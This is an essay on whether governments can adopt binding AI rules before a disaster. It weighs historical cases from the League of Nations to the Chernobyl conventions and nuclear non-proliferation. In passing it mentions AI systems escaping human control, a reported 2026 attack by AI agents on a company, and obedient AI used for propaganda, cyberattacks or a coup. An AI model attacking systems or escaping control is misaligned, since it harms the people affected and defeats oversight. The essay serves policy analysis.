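# Whether binding AI governance can be adopted before a galvanizing catastrophe

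## The claim, the argument behind it and the terms it uses

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy disagree about whether governments will adopt binding rules for AI before a disaster forces them to. Companies and countries have issued hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles on AI. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that most of the international ones are not binding. Many people who work on the subject expect this to continue until AI causes great and visible harm. They point out that the League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and international nuclear inspection followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Others reply that states have sometimes agreed on rules before a disaster, and that the first AI disaster may leave no chance to act afterwards.

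A binding rule creates a legal duty, in a treaty, a statute or a constitution, and attaches some consequence to breach. The European Union's AI Act, for example, is binding, and regulators can fine companies that breach it. Pledges and declarations are not binding in this sense. The "morally binding" accord that Donald Trump and the heads of the largest US AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is a pledge. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the accord recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

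### Obedient AI and its principal

AI can be dangerous even when humans control it perfectly, though much writing on AI risk concerns systems that escape human control. The principal of an AI system is the person, company or government whose instructions it carries out. For example, when the US Department of Defense uses Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, the department is the principal. Obedient AI reliably does what its principal wants, so the danger lies in what the principal wants. If its principal tells it to fake a president's voice or break into an electoral commission's computers, an obedient system will do so as competently as it would do a harmless task.

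*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, lists four sources of catastrophe: failure to control powerful systems, misuse by rogue actors, war between great powers, and "authoritarian lock-in", a regime that nobody can remove any longer. Making AI systems obedient would solve only the first. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, describes how misuse might lead to a coup. Automated propaganda, faked recordings of national leaders and cyberattacks on state infrastructure could together bring down a government.

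Safety from obedient AI therefore depends on someone adopting limits on the principal, such as a law that forbids a government to use AI for mass surveillance of its own citizens. Existing limits are often much weaker. Chesterman mentions the public dispute of early 2026 in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Department of Defense not to use Claude for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Such a request works only as long as the supplier insists on it and the customer goes along. The timing of a legal limit also matters more than it would for aviation safety, for example, because a successful seizure of power, unlike an air crash, may leave no legislature to pass the law.

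A later government can drop a limit that an earlier one adopted. Entrenchment means making a rule hard to repeal or ignore, for example by a supermajority requirement or a treaty. The US Constitution's limits on presidents are entrenched, since an amendment takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule on advanced AI was not entrenched, and Chesterman notes that the next administration declined to enforce it and moved to rescind it.

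### The four premises

The argument from history holds that binding AI rules will come only after a disaster because comparable rules have done so. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Binding institutions that restrain powerful actors have come after disasters.
2. Disasters supply something necessary that foresight does not.
3. AI is not relevantly different from the earlier cases.
4. No AI disaster of the needed kind has happened.

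The conclusion is that governments will not adopt binding AI rules before a galvanizing catastrophe, a disaster severe and visible enough to make them adopt rules they had refused before. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station is a favourite example, because states then signed nuclear safety conventions that, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, Cold War tensions had blocked.

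Premise 1 is a claim about the order of events, which is easy to check for any single institution. But the order alone proves little, because wars and accidents are so common that most institutions were created after one.

Premise 2 has to explain why a disaster would lead to binding governance when the warnings officials have already heard have not. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the failure of AI diplomacy on incentives rather than a lack of foresight. In their view, the United States has no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspections that would open its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) to outsiders. They think a crisis makes doing nothing worse than cooperating and weakens the people who could veto a deal.

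The effect does not last, because attention drifts and the old interests regroup. A crisis opens a policy window, a short period in which attention, an available proposal and political will coincide and a major change can pass. Political will was missing at the UN talks in Geneva in November 2026 on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), seven countries had proposed negotiations on a rule book, and campaigners counted most states in favour of work toward a treaty. The conference agreed instead to two more years of discussion.

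Contrary to premise 2, a disaster may not be necessary. If a disaster works by making inaction politically risky, anything else that does so might work as well, and an election is the obvious candidate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the US elections of November 2026, puts AI fourth or fifth among the causes of a Democratic landslide and reports that four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development. He still expects a strong AI bill to struggle, since overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Public alarm can evidently change election results without a disaster, but it is less clear that it can sway a president who opposes regulation.

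Premise 3 extends the argument from wars and reactors to AI. The usual comparison is with nuclear weapons, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the objection that governments disagree about the risks of AI but responded in unison to Hiroshima. This objection is weaker than it looks, because it compares AI before any disaster with nuclear weapons after one, and anybody who accepts premise 1 would expect that difference. Two other differences seem more serious. Private companies make most of the important decisions about advanced AI, as Chesterman stresses, so governments have less direct control over it than they had over the bomb. And the first real AI disaster could be one from which nobody recovers, either because humans have lost control of a system or because an obedient system has made its principal impossible to remove. A government that believed this would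 have a reason to act early that it never had with power stations.

Premise 4 depends heavily on what counts as a disaster "of the needed kind". In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave Gilman some examples: hackers blacking out a whole country or paralysing its banks and payments for weeks, or the release of an engineered pathogen. On 20 November 2026, in an interview with Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton still spoke of an AI Chernobyl as something to come.

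A warning shot is an event short of the feared catastrophe that makes the danger evident to the public and to decision-makers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical one, in which governments recognise that an AI system has become a major problem, delete every copy of it, conclude that worse is coming and agree to restrict the size of new training runs. People disagree about whether the real incidents of 2026, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, amount to warning shots.

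### The strong form and the weak form

The strong form of the conclusion is that governments will never adopt binding AI rules before a galvanizing catastrophe. The weak form is that they might, but are much less likely to do so before a catastrophe than after one. If the strong form is generalized to other dangers, one clear case of a binding rule adopted without a disaster of the kind it addresses refutes it. The weak form is consistent with many such cases, so testing it requires comparing how often governments adopt binding rules with and without a prior disaster.

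A list of institutions that each followed a disaster gives P(D | R), the share of rules that a disaster preceded, rather than either of these quantities. That share can be high even where disasters make no difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 out of 100 dangerous activities have had a disaster, and that governments regulate half of the 90 and half of the remaining 10. Then 45 of the 50 rules, or 90 per cent, follow a disaster, although the disasters did not make regulation more likely. To find out whether disasters do make it more likely, one also has to look for disasters after which no rule came, and for dangers that governments regulated, or declined to regulate, without a disaster.

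The strong form also can't be tested if people call a disaster galvanizing only once rules have followed it, because any disaster that produced no rules would simply not count as galvanizing enough. A fair test decides beforehand how severe and visible a disaster must be to count. Severity alone is a poor guide to how governments will respond. Russell put Chernobyl at about 4,000 deaths and a trillion dollars in today's money, and COVID-19 at 20 million deaths and 16 trillion dollars, yet Wilkinson and colleagues cite the response to COVID-19 as a cautionary example of governments acting separately.

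Chesterman comes close to the strong form when he writes that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis", though he grants that swift action is sometimes possible. Wilkinson and colleagues hold the weak form, that durable international regimes have rarely come from foresight alone. An earlier Just Security essay, *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, leaves two options, changing the incentives of states and companies or waiting for a crisis. The bleakest version comes from an unnamed head of an AI company who, Russell told Gilman, expects no government to step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive regards that as the best case, since the alternative is something larger and irreversible. NDTV reported that Russell himself said it would take a disaster on that scale to make world leaders act. On military AI, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington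 think tank, told VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that fatal mistakes will recur until a catastrophic one forces a rethink.

Even if binding rules have to wait for a catastrophe, people can prepare for one now. Liao wants governments to work through the scenarios beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues want draft treaties ready to sign and emergency powers tied to a trigger, which is a condition set in advance that brings a rule into effect when it is met. Bank regulation since the 2008 crisis already uses triggers. When a large bank's score passes a set threshold, the bank automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. AI developers have adopted voluntary versions, which *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", under which a company takes a given safety measure if a model reaches a given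 dangerous capability.

Other writers reject waiting outright. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a prohibition now instead of after "another warning shot". *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats the warnings of technology executives as reason enough for urgent legal work. In the lectures that make up *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, calls for immediate action and probably a slowdown. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, but concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist.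 The two camps overlap, because a person can accept both the argument from history, which is a prediction, and these recommendations.

*Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the prediction itself. It points out that the EU, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have all passed laws governing AI within about three years. If any AI law counts, the strong form of the claim is already false. Its defenders can still make a narrower claim about rules that deny the builders and users of the most capable AI something they badly want. A law such as Japan's, which carries no penalties, does not refute that claim.

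### Four questions for every case

Because much depends on the sort of rule involved, it helps to ask four questions about each case. Had harm of the kind the rule addresses already occurred when it was adopted? Was the rule binding? Did it take away an option that a powerful party valued? Did the parties comply with it?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the case supports the argument from history. If it is no, a binding rule counts as an anticipatory agreement, meaning one adopted before the kind of harm it addresses has occurred. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is an example, because it banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any state had put one there. Deciding what counts as the "same kind" of harm still takes judgement, since everybody who negotiated that ban knew what a nuclear weapon had done to Hiroshima. The second question excludes pledges. The third excludes rules by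 which states gave up things they did not want, and it matters especially for obedient AI, since a real limit on a principal would take away something of great value to it. The fourth excludes rules that exist only on paper.

The Chernobyl conventions are at one extreme, because the harm had already occurred and was exactly the kind the treaties address. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September states had adopted two binding treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency, one on early notice of a nuclear accident and one on assistance after it. Even in this textbook case of rules following a disaster, powerful states gave up fairly little. They lost the freedom to keep quiet about an accident, which the Soviet government had valued enough to use for more than two days. Few accidents since then have tested whether states keep their promise to give notice.

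The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, comes closest to the opposite extreme in Chesterman's essay. The treaty is binding, it made chemical manufacturers give up a profitable line of products, and Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. But it is hard to say whether it came before or after the harm. British scientists had reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica two years earlier, while most of the skin cancers that the negotiators feared were still decades away. The treaty was anticipatory if the harm is the cancers, but if the lost ozone counts as harm, it belongs with the response to Chernobyl.

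## The postwar order and nuclear safeguards: which disasters came first

Defenders of premise 1 usually begin with the institutions that states built around the two world wars and the international inspection of nuclear material. The League of Nations and the United Nations fit the premise fairly well. Nuclear inspection fits much less well, because the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led to no international control for more than a decade, and the later steps had other causes.

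### The League and the United Nations

Fighting in the First World War stopped on 11 November 1918. In January 1919, a Paris Peace Conference committee chaired by US president Woodrow Wilson began drafting the Covenant of a League of Nations. The conference adopted it on 28 April, less than six months after the armistice, and the League started work on 10 January 1920.

UN Geneva traces plans for international peace bodies back to the sixteenth century and counts Rousseau, Kant and Bentham among their later authors. Governments acted on a small part of these plans at The Hague in 1899, when they adopted a convention on the peaceful settlement of disputes and created the Permanent Court of Arbitration. A second conference of 44 states accepted compulsory arbitration in principle in 1907, but states still did not have to bring their disputes to the court. In July 1914 Serbia offered to take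 its quarrel with Austria-Hungary to the court, and Austria-Hungary declared war three days later.

The comparison supports premise 1. Before the First World War, states acting on foresight created a court that did not limit what any great power could do. After the war, members of the League promised to try arbitration or an inquiry before fighting, and to wait three months after the result. But the US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, so the United States never joined. Japan and Italy broke the promise within sixteen years, in Manchuria and Ethiopia. The League's rules were binding, but these violations mean it fails the test of compliance.

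The Allies planned the United Nations while they were still fighting. *Preparatory Years*, an official UN history of the Charter, mentions a US advisory committee of December 1939, almost two years before the United States entered the war. On 14 August 1941 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill issued the Atlantic Charter, which looked forward to a "wider and permanent system of general security". Twenty-six states at war with the Axis endorsed its principles on 1 January 1942. In Moscow in autumn 1943, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China declared that they would create a general organisation. They drafted proposals for it at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, between August and October 1944. At Yalta in February 1945 Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on voting rules for the Security Council that gave each of the five permanent members a veto. Fifty countries signed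 the UN Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945.

When the UN Charter was signed, Germany had surrendered seven weeks earlier, but Japan was still fighting. The first atomic bomb test was three weeks away and Hiroshima 41 days away, so the Charter cannot have been a response to nuclear weapons, and its text does not mention them. It did come after a disaster, since the war had been killing people for years when the planners met. Because they started early, governments already had a draft from the previous autumn by the time victory made agreement possible.

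The new economic institutions are a less obvious case. Delegates from 44 nations met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, from 1 to 22 July 1944, while the war continued, and wrote the charters of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which took effect on 27 December 1945. The planners mainly wanted to prevent a repeat of the 1930s, when governments raised tariffs, devalued their currencies against one another and formed closed trading blocs. Harry Dexter White at the US Treasury and John Maynard Keynes in London were each drafting a remedy by early 1942. Governments had tried to agree on one at the London Economic Conference of 1933, in the depths of the Depression, but failed when Roosevelt refused to stabilise the dollar. The Depression was severe and visible, but it led to a monetary treaty only after a world war had changed who held power.

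### Why victors bind themselves

*After Victory*, by the political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2000), examines the settlements of 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945. Each followed a major war that had destroyed the existing order and left one or a few states with what he calls a "windfall" of power. In his theory, the winner can then dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to turn its advantage into an order they will accept.

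Ikenberry explains the third choice, in which the winner limits itself, as a trade. Weaker states fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them, and they will commit themselves only if it gives them some assurance. The winner gives up some freedom now in exchange for rules that favour it and may last longer than its lead. The states make this trade through institutions because institutions commit both sides. He compares such a settlement to a constitution, which makes losing an election bearable by limiting what the winning party can do.

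He expects more of this self-binding when the postwar power gap is larger and when the states involved are democracies, whose commitments he considers harder to reverse. This is his explanation for why there was so much more of it after 1945 than after 1919. From 1944 to 1951, the United States led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods institutions, NATO and a set of alliances in Asia.

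In Ikenberry's account, the war matters because it produced a decisive winner and cleared away the old arrangements, not because of how many people died. An AI disaster of the sort Stuart Russell described to Gilman, such as a nationwide blackout, might be terrible and still do neither. The United States and China would be about as strong as before, with the same companies and the same reasons to distrust each other. Anyone who expects such a disaster to change AI governance as the end of the war changed world politics needs to explain it by a different mechanism.

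Ikenberry's theory is also limited evidence for premise 1. He studies settlements after major wars, so his list cannot show how often the international order changes without one. He notes that many people saw the end of the Cold War as another such moment, although no great war preceded it. He also admits that the United States tried to bind other states while keeping as much freedom as it could for itself. The veto, for example, lets the most powerful members block action against themselves. Randall Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, calls the book a "hugely successful first step" but doubts its central idea of binding institutions. If Schweller is right, 1945 is even weaker evidence that disasters lead powerful states to accept real limits.

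### Hiroshima and the failure of 1946

The atomic bombs fell on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki on 9 August. People who built them had known of the danger. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Niels Bohr had appealed unsuccessfully to Roosevelt and Churchill for international control.

Diplomats moved quickly after the bombings. The United States, Britain and Canada agreed on an approach in November 1945, and the Soviet Union accepted most of it in Moscow in December. The UN's first resolution, which EBSCO dates to 24 January 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, developed the US plan with advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the ideas.

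Their report of 17 March 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry worldwide. They argued that inspectors who only looked for cheating would have a hopeless job if national governments ran plants that could make either fuel or bombs. If the Authority alone could lawfully run such plants, any national plant would be proof of a violation. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, they also argued that an agency that only policed others would not know the technology well enough to recognise new threats.

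Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to presidents, made one major change to the plan when he presented it to the Commission on 14 June, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts. He added enforcement, which Acheson's group had left out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no state could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban nuclear weapons first and only then discuss how to check compliance. He also refused to give up the veto.

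The dispute over the order of steps was sincere and serious, because each side's plan would have left the other unprotected during the transition. Under the American plan, the United States would keep its bombs until controls were working, while the Soviet Union opened its territory to a foreign authority and gave up its own attempt to build a bomb. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before controls were working. Washington would not do that while it was bringing its army home and Soviet troops stood in central Europe.

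The Commission approved its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Department of Energy dates the vote to 31 December 1946, but a press dispatch by Kihss, in *1946*, is dated 30 December. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

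Soviet archives make it doubtful that better wording would have saved the Baruch Plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, the month of the bombings. In November 1946 he approved a line in the Soviet proposals calling for permanent international control, but the Wilson Center warns that this does not mean he thought an agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb. A Soviet diplomat had privately told Baruch's aide that his country wanted to act "without any interference or control from the outside". The Americans never considered concessions on the plan's main structure.

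This is a problem for premise 2. Hiroshima was about as severe and visible as a single event can be, and for a few months it made a radical proposal for international control respectable. But the disaster had happened to Japan, an occupied country with no seat on the Commission. The two governments that had to agree, the American and the Soviet, had seen the bomb's power without suffering from it. Hiroshima persuaded Stalin that he needed the bomb, and American leaders, who believed it had helped them win the war, concluded that they should keep it.

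Misuse of obedient AI could well follow the same pattern. The bomb did what the people who ordered its use wanted, so it was a success for them despite being a catastrophe for the victims. If a government used AI to disable a rival's defences or crush an uprising, other governments might be horrified and also want the same system.

Hiroshima did quickly lead to one binding domestic law, the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act moved the bomb from military to civilian management and gave the US government ownership of all fissile material (uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction). It also ended most sharing of nuclear information, even with Britain. These rules restricted private companies and allies but left the government with a monopoly.

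### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949 and Britain followed in 1952. On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a more modest plan than Baruch's, to the UN General Assembly. Governments would hand some fissile material to an international agency, which would help countries use it for power, medicine and farming. States approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 23 October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957, almost twelve years after Hiroshima.

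The agency's inspections, known as safeguards, initially covered only material and equipment that came through the agency or that states chose to submit, so a government that wanted nothing from the agency could avoid them. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point out that the agency still cannot punish violators. Its board can report them to the Security Council, but the Council's decision is subject to the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

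States accepted inspection partly because it came with nuclear assistance. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND Corporation report, Vermeer (2024) accepts that one such assistance program, Atoms for Peace, probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, but also cites the view that it produced many of the most important parts of today's system for preventing that spread.

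In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. During the crisis their leaders' messages took hours to arrive, and on 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

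The Cuban missile crisis was a near miss, not a galvanizing catastrophe, because the feared war did not happen. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) overstates the crisis's role when it argues that effective nuclear treaties emerged only after this near miss and two decades of escalation. Negotiations on a test ban had begun in 1958, four years before the crisis, partly because fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 had hit Japanese fishermen and Marshall Islanders. The crisis made those talks more urgent. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty also left out underground tests, because the two sides could not agree on inspections, and both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

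The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had even less to do with a particular disaster. Ireland had raised the idea in 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously endorsed it in December 1961, ten months before the Cuban crisis. The main worry was that nuclear weapons would spread to many more countries. Vermeer quotes President Kennedy's prediction that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". China became the fifth country to test a nuclear weapon in October 1964. The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970.

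Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to accept safeguards. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep theirs and promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The IAEA's board approved a model for the safeguards agreements in 1971. The model covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, so a state can no longer choose which items to submit.

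Forgoing nuclear weapons was a real sacrifice for countries such as West Germany, Japan and Sweden, all of which could have built a bomb. The superpowers gave up very little, since neither wanted its allies or clients to have one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the 2025 review, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' view that the superpowers could agree on the NPT because each had become able to destroy the other and each preferred a world with fewer nuclear states. That mutual vulnerability came from the arms race that the Baruch Plan had failed to prevent.

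India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Even so, Vermeer counts only ten states that have ever acquired nuclear weapons, out of dozens that could have, and one of them, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. The treaty probably helped, although American security guarantees also gave many countries a reason to do without a bomb.

### India, Iraq and Chernobyl

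On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that used plutonium from a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had not signed the NPT, so it did not break the treaty, but its test exposed a gap in the export rules. The main exporting countries began meeting in London, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 published common guidelines for nuclear sales, which are not legally binding.

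Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities and found the declared material in place. After the US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, inspectors with a Security Council mandate discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme, some of it at a site the agency had been visiting for years. Safeguards had been designed to check declared material and were poor at detecting undeclared material. On 15 May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol. Each state decides whether to adopt it, and those that do must report far more of their nuclear activity and give inspectors access to more places at short notice.

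The discovery that Iraq had cheated was enough to bring about a stronger rule, even though nobody had died from an Iraqi bomb, but the cheating was discovered only after Iraq lost a war. Iran's case began similarly, according to Wasil and colleagues. An exile group exposed a hidden programme in 2002, the IAEA found violations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits and extensive inspection. In 2018 the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions, and Iran then began to reduce its compliance.

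Chernobyl was the disaster that led most directly to a treaty. Workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, detected the radiation on 28 April 1986, two days after the reactor exploded, and the Soviet government did not give the IAEA a full account until 25 August. The conventions on notification and assistance followed on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, attributes the speed with which Chernobyl led to new law, five months, to conditions that already existed. The fallout crossed borders, and its source was not in doubt. The IAEA had experts whom both blocs trusted and lawyers who could draft, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness also helped. The newsletter's comparisons with treaties that took nine or twenty years exaggerate the agency's contribution because, as it admits, those treaties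 were much more complicated. Still, the explanation is plausible, since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which harmed no neighbouring country, led to no treaty, and Fukushima in 2011 led only to a non-binding action plan. By the time of Chernobyl, the IAEA had existed for 29 years, and governments had created it to spread nuclear technology as well as to watch over it.

The duty to give notice does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which states may report voluntarily. A treaty on reactor safety did not come until June 1994, and it relies on states reviewing one another's reports.

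### The dates side by side

| Event | Rule | Delay | What the rule bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, ended 11 November 1918 | League Covenant, 28 April 1919 | 5½ months | Members, to try arbitration or inquiry before war; the US never joined |
| Depression of the 1930s | Bretton Woods agreements, 22 July 1944 | More than a decade | Members' exchange rates |
| Second World War, from September 1939 | UN Charter, 26 June 1945 | None; signed before Japan's surrender | All members' use of force, with a veto for five of them |
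| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, August 1945 | IAEA Statute, 23 October 1956 | 11 years | States that took the agency's help or volunteered for inspection |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline, 20 June 1963; Partial Test Ban, 5 August 1963 | 8 and 9 months | Tests above ground and under water, but not underground |
| No single event; China's test in October 1964 was the fifth country's first | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1 July 1968 | Nearly 4 years | States without nuclear weapons |
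| India's test, 18 May 1974 | Suppliers' guidelines, 1978 | Nearly 4 years | Nobody in law; exporters by agreement |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Two IAEA conventions, 26 September 1986 | 5 months | States with civil reactors, to report accidents; all parties, to cooperate on assistance |
| Discovery of Iraq's programme, 1991 | Model Additional Protocol, 15 May 1997 | 6 years | States that choose to conclude a protocol |

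The length of each delay depends on which event is paired with the rule, which is partly a matter of judgement. If the Partial Test Ban is counted from the fallout on the fishermen in 1954, the delay is nine years instead of nine months. But no reasonable pairing makes Hiroshima the immediate cause of nuclear safeguards. A failed plan, an arms race and an American offer to share the technology came between the bombings and the statute.

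Nuclear safeguards followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when only the United States had the bomb. But the negotiators of the 1960s most feared a nuclear war between two countries that both had it, which has still not happened. Relative to that war, the NPT is an anticipatory agreement.

A defender of premise 1 can answer that nobody would have negotiated the NPT without knowing what had happened at Hiroshima. That may be true, but it cannot be checked, because there is only one history of the nuclear age. The answer also changes the claim. If knowledge of Hiroshima was enough for a treaty 23 years later, then a treaty does not need a new disaster each time, only a convincing demonstration of what the technology can do. The hydrogen bomb suggests that the demonstration need not be a disaster in war. No country has used one against an enemy, and governments learned to fear it from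 tests, though a 1954 test did hurt people.

The agreements that limited the superpowers' own arsenals have not lasted as well as the NPT. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Russia stopped inspections under New START, the last treaty capping the two largest arsenals, and suspended its participation in 2023. New START expired in February 2026, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that this left the two countries without a binding arms control agreement for the first time in more than fifty years. Both governments understood the danger and remembered the Cuban missile crisis, but nothing in these treaties prevented a government from leaving them or letting them lapse.

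### What the comparison with AI can bear

People who draw lessons for AI from this history disagree about how far it transfers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that use the nuclear case and collects the objections, among them that private companies play a leading role in AI. AI is also a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device. Software is harder to detect and monitor than uranium, and AI develops faster than institutions usually do. The IAEA, which many proposals for AI take as their model, has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

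In 1946, the governments that mattered most did not agree on how to respond to Hiroshima. The ten votes for the Commission's report came mostly from states close to the United States, and the only other country racing to build a bomb abstained. The review's critics also overlook this when they object that governments responded in unison to Hiroshima but have not done so over AI. At best, governments shared a sense of alarm, which did not lead to control.

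The review argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful without being close. Ideas such as deterrence help people describe the rivalry over AI, failed plans show what to avoid, and the Acheson-Lilienthal report makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That seems right, but the review selected works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so most of them were bound to find some. The review also repeats a caution from several of these works that the nuclear age is a single case, with no counterfactual to compare it against.

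The most practical disagreement concerns verification. Many of the works propose treating advanced chips like fissile material, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make them. Sastry and colleagues, who develop the idea, acknowledge that chips emit no radiation that inspectors could detect. They also acknowledge that releasing a trained model's weights has no close nuclear parallel, since anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. Baker, who studied how states verified nuclear treaties, is more hopeful. He thinks verifying AI agreements could become no harder than the problems inspectors have handled before, if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

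Nuclear history gives little reason to expect safeguards to be developed in advance. The IAEA learned to look for undeclared material only after Iraq had hidden some, more than thirty years after the agency opened. Boudreaux and colleagues draw a political lesson from the failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946, that a proposal which locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rival. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers see restraint as being in their common interest, and for nuclear weapons that took more than twenty years. Counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a delay as long as the one from Hiroshima to the IAEA's statute would end in February 2034.

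## Why disasters lead to binding rules, and how often they do

Governments took eleven years after Hiroshima to agree on an inspection agency, but five months after Chernobyl to agree on two treaties. Premise 2 holds that disasters supply something necessary that foresight does not, so its defenders should be able to say what that is and why some disasters supply more of it than others. Political scientists and psychologists have studied the question mostly through hurricanes, oil spills and industrial accidents, which happen often enough to compare.

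### How a disaster opens a policy window

The idea of a policy window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on US health and transport policy for a 1984 book. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises his account as three streams of activity. The problem stream contains everything that competes for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposed solutions, sometimes put forward long before anybody in power wants them. The politics stream includes the party in government, the demands of interest groups and elected officials' sense of the national mood. A major change becomes possible when somebody attaches a proposal to a problem while the politics are favourable.

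Officials usually learn about problems from statistics and from evaluations of existing programmes. Kingdon thought that such information often fails to get their attention without what he called a focusing event. This could be a disaster, but it could also be a symbol that catches on or a policymaker's own experience.

Thomas Birkland, who has studied focusing events since the 1990s, uses a narrower definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, and affects an identifiable place or group. Officials and the public also learn of it at almost the same time, so people who would prefer to keep the problem quiet can't. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will attract. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference draft, he concedes that his theory can be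 applied only in retrospect, since observers have to see an event's effects before they can judge how focal it was. The theory can therefore explain why the Chernobyl conventions passed, but it cannot predict that an AI disaster would have the same effect.

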